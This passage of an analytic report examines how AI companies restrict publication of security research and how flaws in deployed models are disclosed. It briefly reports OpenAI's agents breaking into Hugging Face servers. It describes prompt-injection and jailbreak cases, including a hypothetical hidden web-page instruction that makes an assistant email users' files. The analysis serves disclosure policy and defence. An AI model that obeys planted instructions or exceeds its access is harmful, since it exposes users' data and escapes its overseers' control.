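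Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a more transparent process. She wrote that she would otherwise leave at a later date. Kacholia refused and ended Gebru's employment immediately, also citing an email in which Gebru had criticised the company to colleagues. Google says Gebru resigned, but she says she was fired.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper was not good enough and that its authors had not followed the approval process. He later objected to citing environmental data that was wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred, and Gebru defended the citation. Dean may have been right about the science, but the procedure gave her little chance to reply. Conference reviewers are often anonymous too, but they write down their objections and authors can answer them.

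Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Google promised that by the middle of the year it would have a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and said that most papers would need no extra vetting.

The lawyers apparently stayed involved. The Next Web's opinion piece *Google channels Big Tobacco with dystopian research censorship* (October 2021) relays an unnamed researcher's complaint that dozens of lawyers who knew little about the technology were going through papers, though one anonymous complaint is weak evidence. The same article quotes a more practical objection from Jack Clark, formerly of OpenAI, who asked why he should collaborate with Google's researchers if an invisible group could interfere with their joint paper. Google's lawyers had changed the text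 of the GPT-2 paper even though two of its authors worked at OpenAI.

### From reputation to competition

Google's next reported change had a commercial purpose. At a meeting in February 2023, Dean told staff to stop sharing papers until the work had become part of a product, according to a Washington Post report from that May quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. He said OpenAI, which had launched ChatGPT three months earlier, had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The Post based its account of the meeting on two anonymous sources.

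Dean had reason to worry, because Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. But a rule about products makes little sense for attacks, which never become products. Google DeepMind researchers still helped publish the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT that November.

By April 2025 Google DeepMind, which now included Google's other main AI laboratory, had a more formal system. The *Financial Times* reported that the company was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) for six months. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, adds that researchers needed several approvals. Other summaries disagree about the delay, which ITdaily gives as up to six months and ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* gives as at least six months.

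Unlike a disclosure window, an embargo is for the benefit of the company that sets it and need not end once a flaw is fixed. The repeated-word paper came out 90 days after OpenAI received a draft. A six-month embargo starting the day OpenAI received the draft would have delayed publication by another three months. The delay would have given OpenAI little extra protection, because it had already begun to block the attack, but other developers would have learned three months later that chat training can hide memorised text without removing it. It is unclear whether DeepMind's embargo applies to papers about security flaws.

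Some researchers left over the new rules. According to ITdaily, one told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was "a career killer". Insiders said that papers on generative AI had become almost impossible to publish, ZDNet Korea reported. DeepMind answered that it still published hundreds of papers. The insiders and DeepMind could both be right if most of those papers were on other subjects.

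Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing another project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under such rules. Her worry is about discoveries a company might want to sell, and publishing an attack on a rival's chatbot raises a different problem.

### The blocked paper on ChatGPT

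DeepMind reportedly refused to publish a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it feared the paper would look like retaliation against OpenAI. It is unclear whether DeepMind blocked one such paper or several. ZDNet Korea describes one, ITdaily describes several, and Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models without giving a number. All three rely on the same newspaper report.

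According to ZDNet Korea, DeepMind said that it publishes papers on security flaws under a responsible disclosure policy and had already published some this way. The repeated-word paper and the paper on finding a model's width are good examples.

The reply does not contradict the allegation. A disclosure policy sets how long researchers wait to publish after warning the developer, but publication review determines whether their paper appears at all, so DeepMind could apply the policy to every paper it releases and still refuse to release one. The reply also leaves unclear whether anyone had told OpenAI about the flaws in the blocked paper. If DeepMind warned OpenAI privately, ChatGPT's users may have lost little, though other developers could not learn from the finding. If it told nobody, the flaws may have gone unfixed.

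Commercial secrecy does not explain this decision well, because an attack on ChatGPT reveals nothing about how Google builds Gemini. Publication would have given OpenAI free security work. The reported reason, that Google did not want to seem hostile, is at least plausible because the two companies compete directly.

Google had already accepted the awkwardness of publishing competitors' flaws in ordinary software. Its Project Zero team holds competitors to the same disclosure deadline as every other vendor, so they have little reason to see any one publication as revenge. DeepMind's managers decide paper by paper, so each published attack on a rival looks like a deliberate choice. If they had a fixed rule for AI flaws, they could point to it when a rival took offence.

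### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

The evidence about other companies is thinner, and some of it comes from people explaining why they joined or left. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 announcement, gave publishing limits as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in October 2024 in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publishing policy. But OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he considered important. Because he worked on policy, his account may not apply to OpenAI's security researchers.

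A later decision by Anthropic, though about talking to evaluators rather than publishing papers, fits the distinction its staff drew for Carlini between safety work and commercial secrets. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except on certain subjects, including the design of its models, where it considered the risk of leaks too high.

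Microsoft has allowed its researchers to publish at least some attack work close to its own business. Several of them co-wrote the paper by Evtimov's group on breaking deployed systems, though we can't tell from one approved paper what Microsoft refuses to let them publish.

The available paper counts are hard to interpret, so they don't give a clear comparison of the companies. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, among more than 1,000 projects in total. The Washington Post, using Google Research's website, counted nearly 500 studies from 2019 to early 2023. These figures presumably measure different things, and neither counts papers on attacks separately.

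Even a careful count of published papers would leave out those a company blocked. Suppose company A publishes 40 of the 50 security papers its staff write, and company B publishes 60 of 200. Company B has the higher count, but it withholds 70% of its papers, compared with 20% at company A.

### What stands behind the review

A company can enforce publication review because it employs the author. Staff agree to keep its information confidential, and anyone who publishes without permission can lose their job. Some contracts continue to restrict what staff may say after they leave. Former staff may also have a financial reason to stay quiet. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity in the company so that he could criticise it.

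Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain became public in a similar way. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was in principle not allowed to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from his 2024 agreement. Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. The Post had read one contract and interviewed two current employees.

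A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not hold people who leave to a contract clause that restricts criticism after employment ends. On 3 November a spokesperson said that new contracts would no longer include that restriction. Google left the clause in existing contracts, and its promise not to enforce it is easier to withdraw than a contract amendment would be. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff wanted the clause removed from those contracts too.

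British law limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show something like a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. Whether disclosing an attack qualifies would depend on what the attack does. A universal jailbreak that helps people make weapons might count as a danger to health and safety, but a way to find a model's width almost certainly would not.

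The clause covers criticism of Google, so it would not explain the blocked ChatGPT paper. It could affect someone who leaves DeepMind for a competitor and then publishes an attack on Gemini. That person might win in court, but few researchers would want to pay for the lawsuit. One employee told the Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

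### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. The dismissals concerned what staff may tell outsiders about the company's models, not an attack paper or any other paper that OpenAI had refused to publish. OpenAI and the three former employees disagree about almost everything else.

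The background was an argument about whether people can monitor how an AI model reasons. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve researchers' ability to do this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff used such written reasoning to investigate how the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR also investigated, and Korbak was its main technical contact at OpenAI.

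On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. He denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI fired the researchers about a week later, in three meetings at the same hour.

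Each of them reports a different explanation:

- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies this. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.
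- Wang says that OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI's research leaders replied in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also said they agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models, and that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

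A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so Wang's case is the least explained of the three.

OpenAI had good reason to protect the design of its models, which is among its most valuable secrets, and disappearing messages would make it hard for any employer to check what staff had shared. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether the penalty was fair. The researchers' belief that OpenAI punished them for their views is also unproven, and the leak investigation could also explain the timing.

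Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations, and wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Security researchers need such rules as much as safety researchers do. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's model has to describe it to outsiders before anyone can fix it, and may have to explain how their own employer's model responds to the same attack.

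## How mergers and reorganisations changed what researchers could publish

Much of what researchers can publish depends on custom, and customs last only while the managers who maintain them stay in charge. A company can therefore change what its staff publish by merging two laboratories or moving one into a product division, without changing its written policy.

Mergers and reorganisations most directly change who approves papers. A manager who runs only a research laboratory gains from a well-received attack paper, but one who also runs a chatbot has to deal with the customers and reporters who react to it. Adding approvers also reduces the number of papers that get through, even if none of the approvers is hostile. If four approvers each pass 90% of papers and decide independently, only about 66% (0.9⁴) get past all four.

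A reorganisation can also change what the company rewards. If managers start to judge a laboratory by its contribution to products, its staff have less reason to spend months writing papers and getting them approved. The laboratory may then publish much less, even if nobody refuses to approve a paper.

Informal permissions are the easiest to lose. A researcher may have an unwritten understanding with a manager that security papers need only a quick look, and it can lapse when the manager leaves or loses control of approvals. Carlini made a similar point when he left Google DeepMind. In his view, what matters is what the people in a company want and what its processes make easy or hard, since the company itself doesn't want anything.

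### Brain joins DeepMind

Until April 2023 Google had two leading AI laboratories. Google Brain was part of Google Research, and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, worked from London under its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis announced that the two would merge under Hassabis to speed up the development of general AI systems. In their announcement, *Google DeepMind*, they described this work as research that would help power Google's next products. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai.

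The announcement listed privacy and security among the subjects that would stay with Google Research. But Carlini worked on them at Brain, so he became part of the new laboratory.

A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the remaining teams that built large models into DeepMind. He also moved the Responsible AI teams there from Google Research, to bring them closer to where Google built its models. People who look for faults can do more good there because they can get a model changed before its release, but they also work for the same leaders as the people whose models they criticise.

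### Why Carlini left

Carlini joined Brain in 2018, after finishing his doctorate, and considered it by far the best place to do open research on the problems he cared about. In March 2025 he announced that he was leaving. He wrote that the most important change in those seven years was Brain's merger into DeepMind, and that he no longer believed DeepMind supported the kind of security and privacy research he liked to do.

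He based his complaint on two beliefs about publication. He believed that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has much to learn quickly and no organisation can work everything out alone. He also believed that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without promotional language or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

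A company could publish every attack, as the first belief requires, but violate the second by softening the wording. Google's lawyers did something close to this when they edited the GPT-2 paper.

Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership, but he called his colleagues and immediate managers fantastic and said they had supported him in every way possible. If he is right, the obstacle was in senior management, where a merger would be most likely to bring change.

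Carlini and other DeepMind researchers published the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT seven months after the merger, and the method for finding a model's width four months after that. Outsiders might therefore have doubted that he had a problem, but Carlini said he had managed to write his papers only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He did not say which papers he meant.

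Carlini's record is weak evidence of how easy publishing was for others, since a well-known researcher can ignore a rule that a new employee would obey. He acknowledged that it was a privilege to be able to leave an otherwise fantastic job over something he found "mildly annoying".

He gave his colleagues a longer explanation, with proposals for improving the process, but saw no compelling public interest in publishing his specific complaints. His account is good evidence that an experienced attack researcher found approval much harder to get than when he joined. It doesn't show which papers reviewers delayed, what they objected to, or whether they ever worried about helping attackers. Outsiders also can't judge whether Google had good reasons in a particular case.

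It is also hard to tell how much of the change the merger caused. The lawyers' edits preceded it by more than two years, and Dean's reported instruction to hold papers back preceded it by two months. Competition with OpenAI may have led to both the stricter rules and the merger, in which case Brain's researchers would have lost some freedom even without the merger. The merger could still have made matters worse by giving the final say to leaders who had no informal agreement with them.

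A month after Carlini's announcement, the *Financial Times* reported DeepMind's six-month embargo. The report supports his general description but not any particular claim about security papers. DeepMind still published some attack research. Its staff co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025.

### Carlini at Anthropic

Carlini considered three options: joining Anthropic, starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, and, briefly, applying for a university post. He gave three reasons for his choice:

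- At a company that trains large models he could influence their design before anyone deployed them, which he thought would have the most impact in the near term.
- He believed he was better at technical work than at advising other people's projects.
- He could leave after two months if the job went badly, whereas he would feel obliged to commit to a nonprofit or a university for at least two or three years.

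He discussed freedom to publish separately, as an objection to joining another large laboratory, and answered that Anthropic's staff seemed to share his philosophy of publishing security research. But he admitted he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He also advised people never to trust a company completely.

An assurance like this is informal permission, which a merger can end. It may have made Anthropic a good place for Carlini, but it is weak evidence of what a less famous colleague is allowed to publish there.

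He planned to stay for a year and then reconsider. He was still there in April 2026, when Wilson and Gray interviewed him about using AI models to find flaws in software (*Feature Interview*, 2026). By then his work had broadened. In November 2025 he published an essay on how criminals could use language models for blackmail, and in February 2026 he described building a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, with a team of Claude models (both linked in Willison, 2026). According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, part of his job is to test whether hackers could use Anthropic's models for espionage, theft or sabotage.

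That job led him to argue for delaying the release of a new Anthropic model, Mythos. In early March 2026 he showed an audience of security specialists how he had used Anthropic's AI to find and exploit a serious flaw in Ghost, a web-publishing program, and another in the Linux operating system. He had never found a flaw in either before. Two days later he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet," according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. He called it the first model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale.

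In April Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of partners instead of releasing it publicly, though it is unclear how much his note influenced the decision. By June he was instead arguing for release, as part of a team Anthropic sent to Washington after the US government restricted Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. The team argued that releasing it was better for the world than withholding it.

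The March advice seems consistent with his belief in openness, even though in 2019 he had thought OpenAI "unreasonable" for suggesting that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release. His rule was about publishing research on flaws. Anyone with access to Mythos could search for flaws in other people's software before the owners had repaired them, which a paper on how a defence fails doesn't make possible. The word "yet" also suggests a delay to let defenders catch up, which is the reasoning behind a disclosure window.

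The March episode is stronger evidence of his independence, because he was advising his employer to postpone selling a product, whereas his argument in June matched Anthropic's commercial interest. Neither episode shows whether Anthropic would let him publish an attack that badly embarrassed the company, which is closer to what he had complained about at Google.

### Meta reorganises FAIR

Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research, FAIR, went through several reorganisations. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded it in 2013 to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". For *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, Goldman (2025) interviewed seven former Meta employees about what followed. One who left FAIR in 2021 remembered that researchers used to suggest a project to their manager and then start work on it.

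In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, and many researchers left. In January 2024 it combined FAIR with the group that made its generative AI products. Former employees complained that the company then favoured products over open-ended research and gave FAIR less computing power than the product teams. Meta declined to discuss how it allocated computing power and said its commitment to FAIR remained strong.

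These moves did not obviously stop FAIR from publishing, even if they made researchers unhappy. In February 2023, after joining Reality Labs, it released the language model Llama with a research paper.

In 2025 Meta made FAIR part of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That autumn The Information reported that FAIR's papers now had to pass an additional review. Two people described the requirement, and six said that some researchers saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta had also pressed FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which could help competitors.

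A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*. The denial is compatible with the extra review, since a reviewer can delay or reword a paper without blocking it. People who spend more time on products will also probably write fewer papers. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how many drafts FAIR's staff submitted before and after the change, how long approval took and what reviewers cut. It is also unclear whether the new review treated security papers differently.

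According to two of The Information's sources, the changes bothered LeCun so much that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says he was also reacting to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as chief scientist of the whole organisation. Zuckerberg was also spending heavily on large language models, which LeCun had long argued would not lead to human-level intelligence.

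In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta and start a company to build his alternative, systems that learn how the physical world works. The publication review may have contributed, but the disagreement about which kind of AI to build would have been enough reason to leave.

Some former Meta employees thought the emphasis on products was reasonable. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, described the earlier years as a honeymoon and the return to products as a natural evolution. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, told Goldman that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities money without conditions and keep their own laboratories close to products.

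Meijer's proposal would suit some attack research, because a university team can attack a downloadable model or query a commercial one and publish the result without any company's approval. But the team usually can't test a model before release or see its training data. When Carlini's group attacked GPT-2, only OpenAI could check the recovered passages against the training data. If companies leave attack research to universities, the researchers lose access to some of the evidence.

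### What the staffing figures measure

Departure figures might show whether stricter publication rules drive researchers away. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

| Company | People hired for each person who left | Annual growth in these jobs |
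|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in the second quarter of 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not given |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind still hires more people than it loses, but its ratio of hires to departures has fallen. In the 12 months before August 2026, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2022–23 DeepMind did 49% of the hiring for these jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it did only 18.6%.

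The ratio of hires to departures can fall because more people leave or because the laboratory hires fewer. Suppose a laboratory hires 120 people in a quarter and loses 10, a ratio of 12 to 1. The ratio drops to 2 to 1 if departures rise to 60, but also if departures stay at 10 and hiring falls to 20. In the first case the laboratory has a problem keeping people, while in the second it may simply have slowed its expansion.

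Growth also distorts the comparison between companies. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 researchers and lose 10 a year. To grow by 152%, as Anthropic did, the first must hire 162 people, so its ratio of hires to departures is about 16 to 1. To grow by 27%, as DeepMind did, the second must hire only 37, so its ratio is 3.7 to 1. The ratios differ by a factor of more than four, even though staff are equally likely to leave either laboratory.

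The starting point, the second quarter of 2023, may exaggerate DeepMind's decline because Google merged Brain into DeepMind that quarter. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals, the 12 to 1 ratio reflects the merger as well as ordinary hiring. Nolan doesn't say whether it did. The end point is also provisional, because Zeki compiled its data in August, before the third quarter was over.

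Zeki found what Nolan calls a net loss of specialists in large language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. The figures suggest that they were becoming a smaller part of the staff, but do not show that their number fell, because the two groups were different sizes. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures. Their number would fall only if DeepMind hired fewer than about 1.2 people per departure.

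### Other reasons to leave

Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive. That is plausible, but much else changed at DeepMind in the same period.

Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people left because of generous offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Share ownership could explain much of the movement to Anthropic. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that the company has since filed the registration document for a public offering. Share ownership explains moves to Meta less well, because Meta's shares have traded publicly for years, but Meta had been making aggressive offers.

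Staff gave two further reasons, both unrelated to publishing, in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said that people burned out. Alex Turner, of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks.

The shift to products is harder to separate from the publication rules as a reason for leaving. A former engineer told Nolan that people who came before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products. DeepMind reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold, some of them to work on Gemini. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper have left. A reassigned scientist might resent the new job, the stricter rules or both, and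 a record of who changed employer doesn't show which.

Where researchers went is some evidence that limits on publishing weren't the main reason they left. Meta would be a strange choice for people mostly looking for freedom to publish, since it had reportedly just made FAIR's rules stricter. Anthropic keeps its work on training models private, as Carlini noted when he joined. Someone who wants to publish everything would do better at a university. Security researchers may be an exception, because Anthropic's staff told Carlini that they wanted to share safety work, but Zeki's published figures don't count security researchers separately.

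A better test would compare how often researchers left before and after the embargo began, both for those whose papers fell under it and for similar colleagues whose papers didn't. If the first group became much more likely to leave while both groups had the same pay offers, publication rules would be a convincing explanation. DeepMind presumably has the records to make this comparison. Until someone makes it, Carlini's statement is stronger evidence than the staffing data for the claim that publication rules can make a researcher leave, though it concerns only one person.

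### DeepMind's new leadership

On 5 August 2026 Google changed DeepMind's leadership again. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would give up daily management to become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean left to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior Google engineer.

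Some DeepMind engineers feared that the laboratory was losing its independence, because it no longer had its own chief executive and its new head worked at Google's California headquarters. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) supports this view, reporting that Google made him its chief AI architect in June 2025, based in California and reporting directly to Pichai. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, thought the change mattered more. In an interview summarised by Infobae, he said it ended the era in which a leading global AI laboratory worked from London, though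 he did not see it as a defeat for Hassabis.

Neither executive mentioned publication in their message. Three weeks later, in an article on staffing, Nolan still described the review and embargo as the *Financial Times* had reported them in 2025, and mentioned no revision. There is no good evidence that the rules became stricter or looser after the change, though Google could have altered them without announcing it.

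Under the new arrangement, Kavukcuoglu oversees advanced AI research, the development of Gemini and the Gemini app. If a DeepMind researcher finds a serious flaw in Gemini, the same executive is responsible for both the researcher and the product. He can order a repair quickly, but he also has more reason to worry about how a paper about it would look.

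## How flaws in deployed models are reported and made public

An attack researcher whose employer allows publication still has to decide whom to warn first, what to tell them and how long to wait. For ordinary software, coordinated disclosure offers fairly settled answers. The finder and the developer go through seven steps:

1. The finder records the flaw and how to reproduce it.
2. The finder works out which developers' products have it.
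3. The finder reports it to those developers privately.
4. Each developer triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.
5. The developer fixes the flaw.
6. The developer or the finder retests the product to see whether the attack still works.
7. One or both of them publish the details, with advice for users.

Every step of reporting a flaw and making it public is harder when the flaw is in a model. In a hypothetical case, a researcher hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page emails the user's private files to a stranger in 3 of 50 trials.

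### Recording a flaw that comes and goes

Most software flaws produce the same failure each time the same version of a program receives the same input. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same web page can make it leak data in one trial but not in the next. A single transcript shows that the leak can happen but not how often. The developer needs the rate to judge the danger and, later, to tell whether a fix has worked.

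The researcher's best estimate is 3/50, or 6%, but 50 trials can't pin the rate down. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 50, the interval is (0.098 ± 0.076) / 1.077, so the assistant might leak files on anywhere from about 2% to 16% of visits.

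Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that nobody can reproduce a problem in a hosted model once the developer has dealt with it. The finder's notes may then be the only evidence that the problem existed.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard form so that finders know what to report. Their article summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. The finder identifies the system, states when the flaw appeared, describes it, explains how to reproduce it and names the policies it violates. Tags help the developer prioritise reports. If the flaw is in the model's outputs, the finder should also state how often relevant prompts produce bad outputs.

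Developers can reasonably ask how often a flaw appears, but they also need the prompts used, because the rate depends heavily on which prompts the finder counts. An attacker will use whatever wording works best, so a rate averaged over several clumsy wordings makes the flaw look rarer than it would be in practice.

### Working out who has the flaw

A company that sells an email assistant may have built it on another company's model. If the model follows instructions it should ignore, and the assistant lets it send files without asking the user, files can leak. Either company could prevent this, so both need the report, but the person who finds the flaw may not know whose model the assistant uses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that application makers either forward such reports to the model's developer or say publicly which AI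 services they depend on.

The same web page might also fool rival assistants. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. The companies may then set different timetables, and if the flaw is published as soon as one company agrees, attackers could learn about it before the others have fixed it. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers report a flaw to only one developer or to none.

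Warning every affected company also takes time that researchers may not have planned for. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a review of the ethics of research on attacking and defending language technology, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) note that researchers are under pressure to test more and more models. Researchers can automate the extra experiments but still have to correspond with each company individually.

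A company may even learn of a flaw by accident. Lent and colleagues describe a dilemma in which an industry researcher reviewing an anonymous paper finds that it reveals a severe flaw in their employer's software. Telling the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality that the paper's authors were relying on. The reviewer would not face this choice if the authors had warned the company before submitting. The dilemma seems likely to arise often in AI, where many of the people qualified to review an attack paper work for the companies whose systems are attacked.

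Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center. Someone who found a flaw would send the centre one report, and the centre would pass it on to everyone who could help, including developers of models and applications, suppliers of training data, sites that host downloadable models, and government agencies. The public would get the report after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

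A centre could replace the five timetables with one. It would also create a new risk, because each extra recipient might leak the attack, and the centre would hold working attacks on many companies' models. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that reporting a transferable flaw before a remedy exists can increase the danger.

The centre would also need deadlines it was willing to enforce. If it waited for a fix before publishing, as CERT did in its early years, a jailbreak that nobody can fully fix could stay private forever.

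### Whether anyone will accept the report

Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. For 96 of them (36%), they found no reporting channel, not even an email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address.

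Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model developers did better than the rest, with about half mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. The policies that did mention AI flaws disagreed about which ones counted:

| Kind of flaw | Times included | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
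| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports of flaws that cause harm a security team already recognises, such as a stranger reading a customer's data or copying the company's model. The finder of the email leak would therefore do better to report it as unauthorised access to private files than as a prompt injection, although both descriptions are true.

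Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted proof of an effect on security, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, five cited problems they could not reproduce, and two said they could not patch the flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

Google's first argument holds when a user coaxes a rude answer out of a chatbot, but not when a user gets help with a fraud, because the victim is someone else. Its second argument is a reasonable objection to paying for every jailbreak, since a company could end up paying repeatedly for variations of one problem, but it does not justify refusing the reports. Eight companies, including OpenAI, excluded AI flaws from their reward programmes but accepted unpaid reports of them through a separate form or address.

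Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws mostly pay the same as for other flaws. Of the 33 bug bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale, nine paid more and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues could see only what companies had published, and a company whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Some companies also run private bounties that only invited researchers can see.

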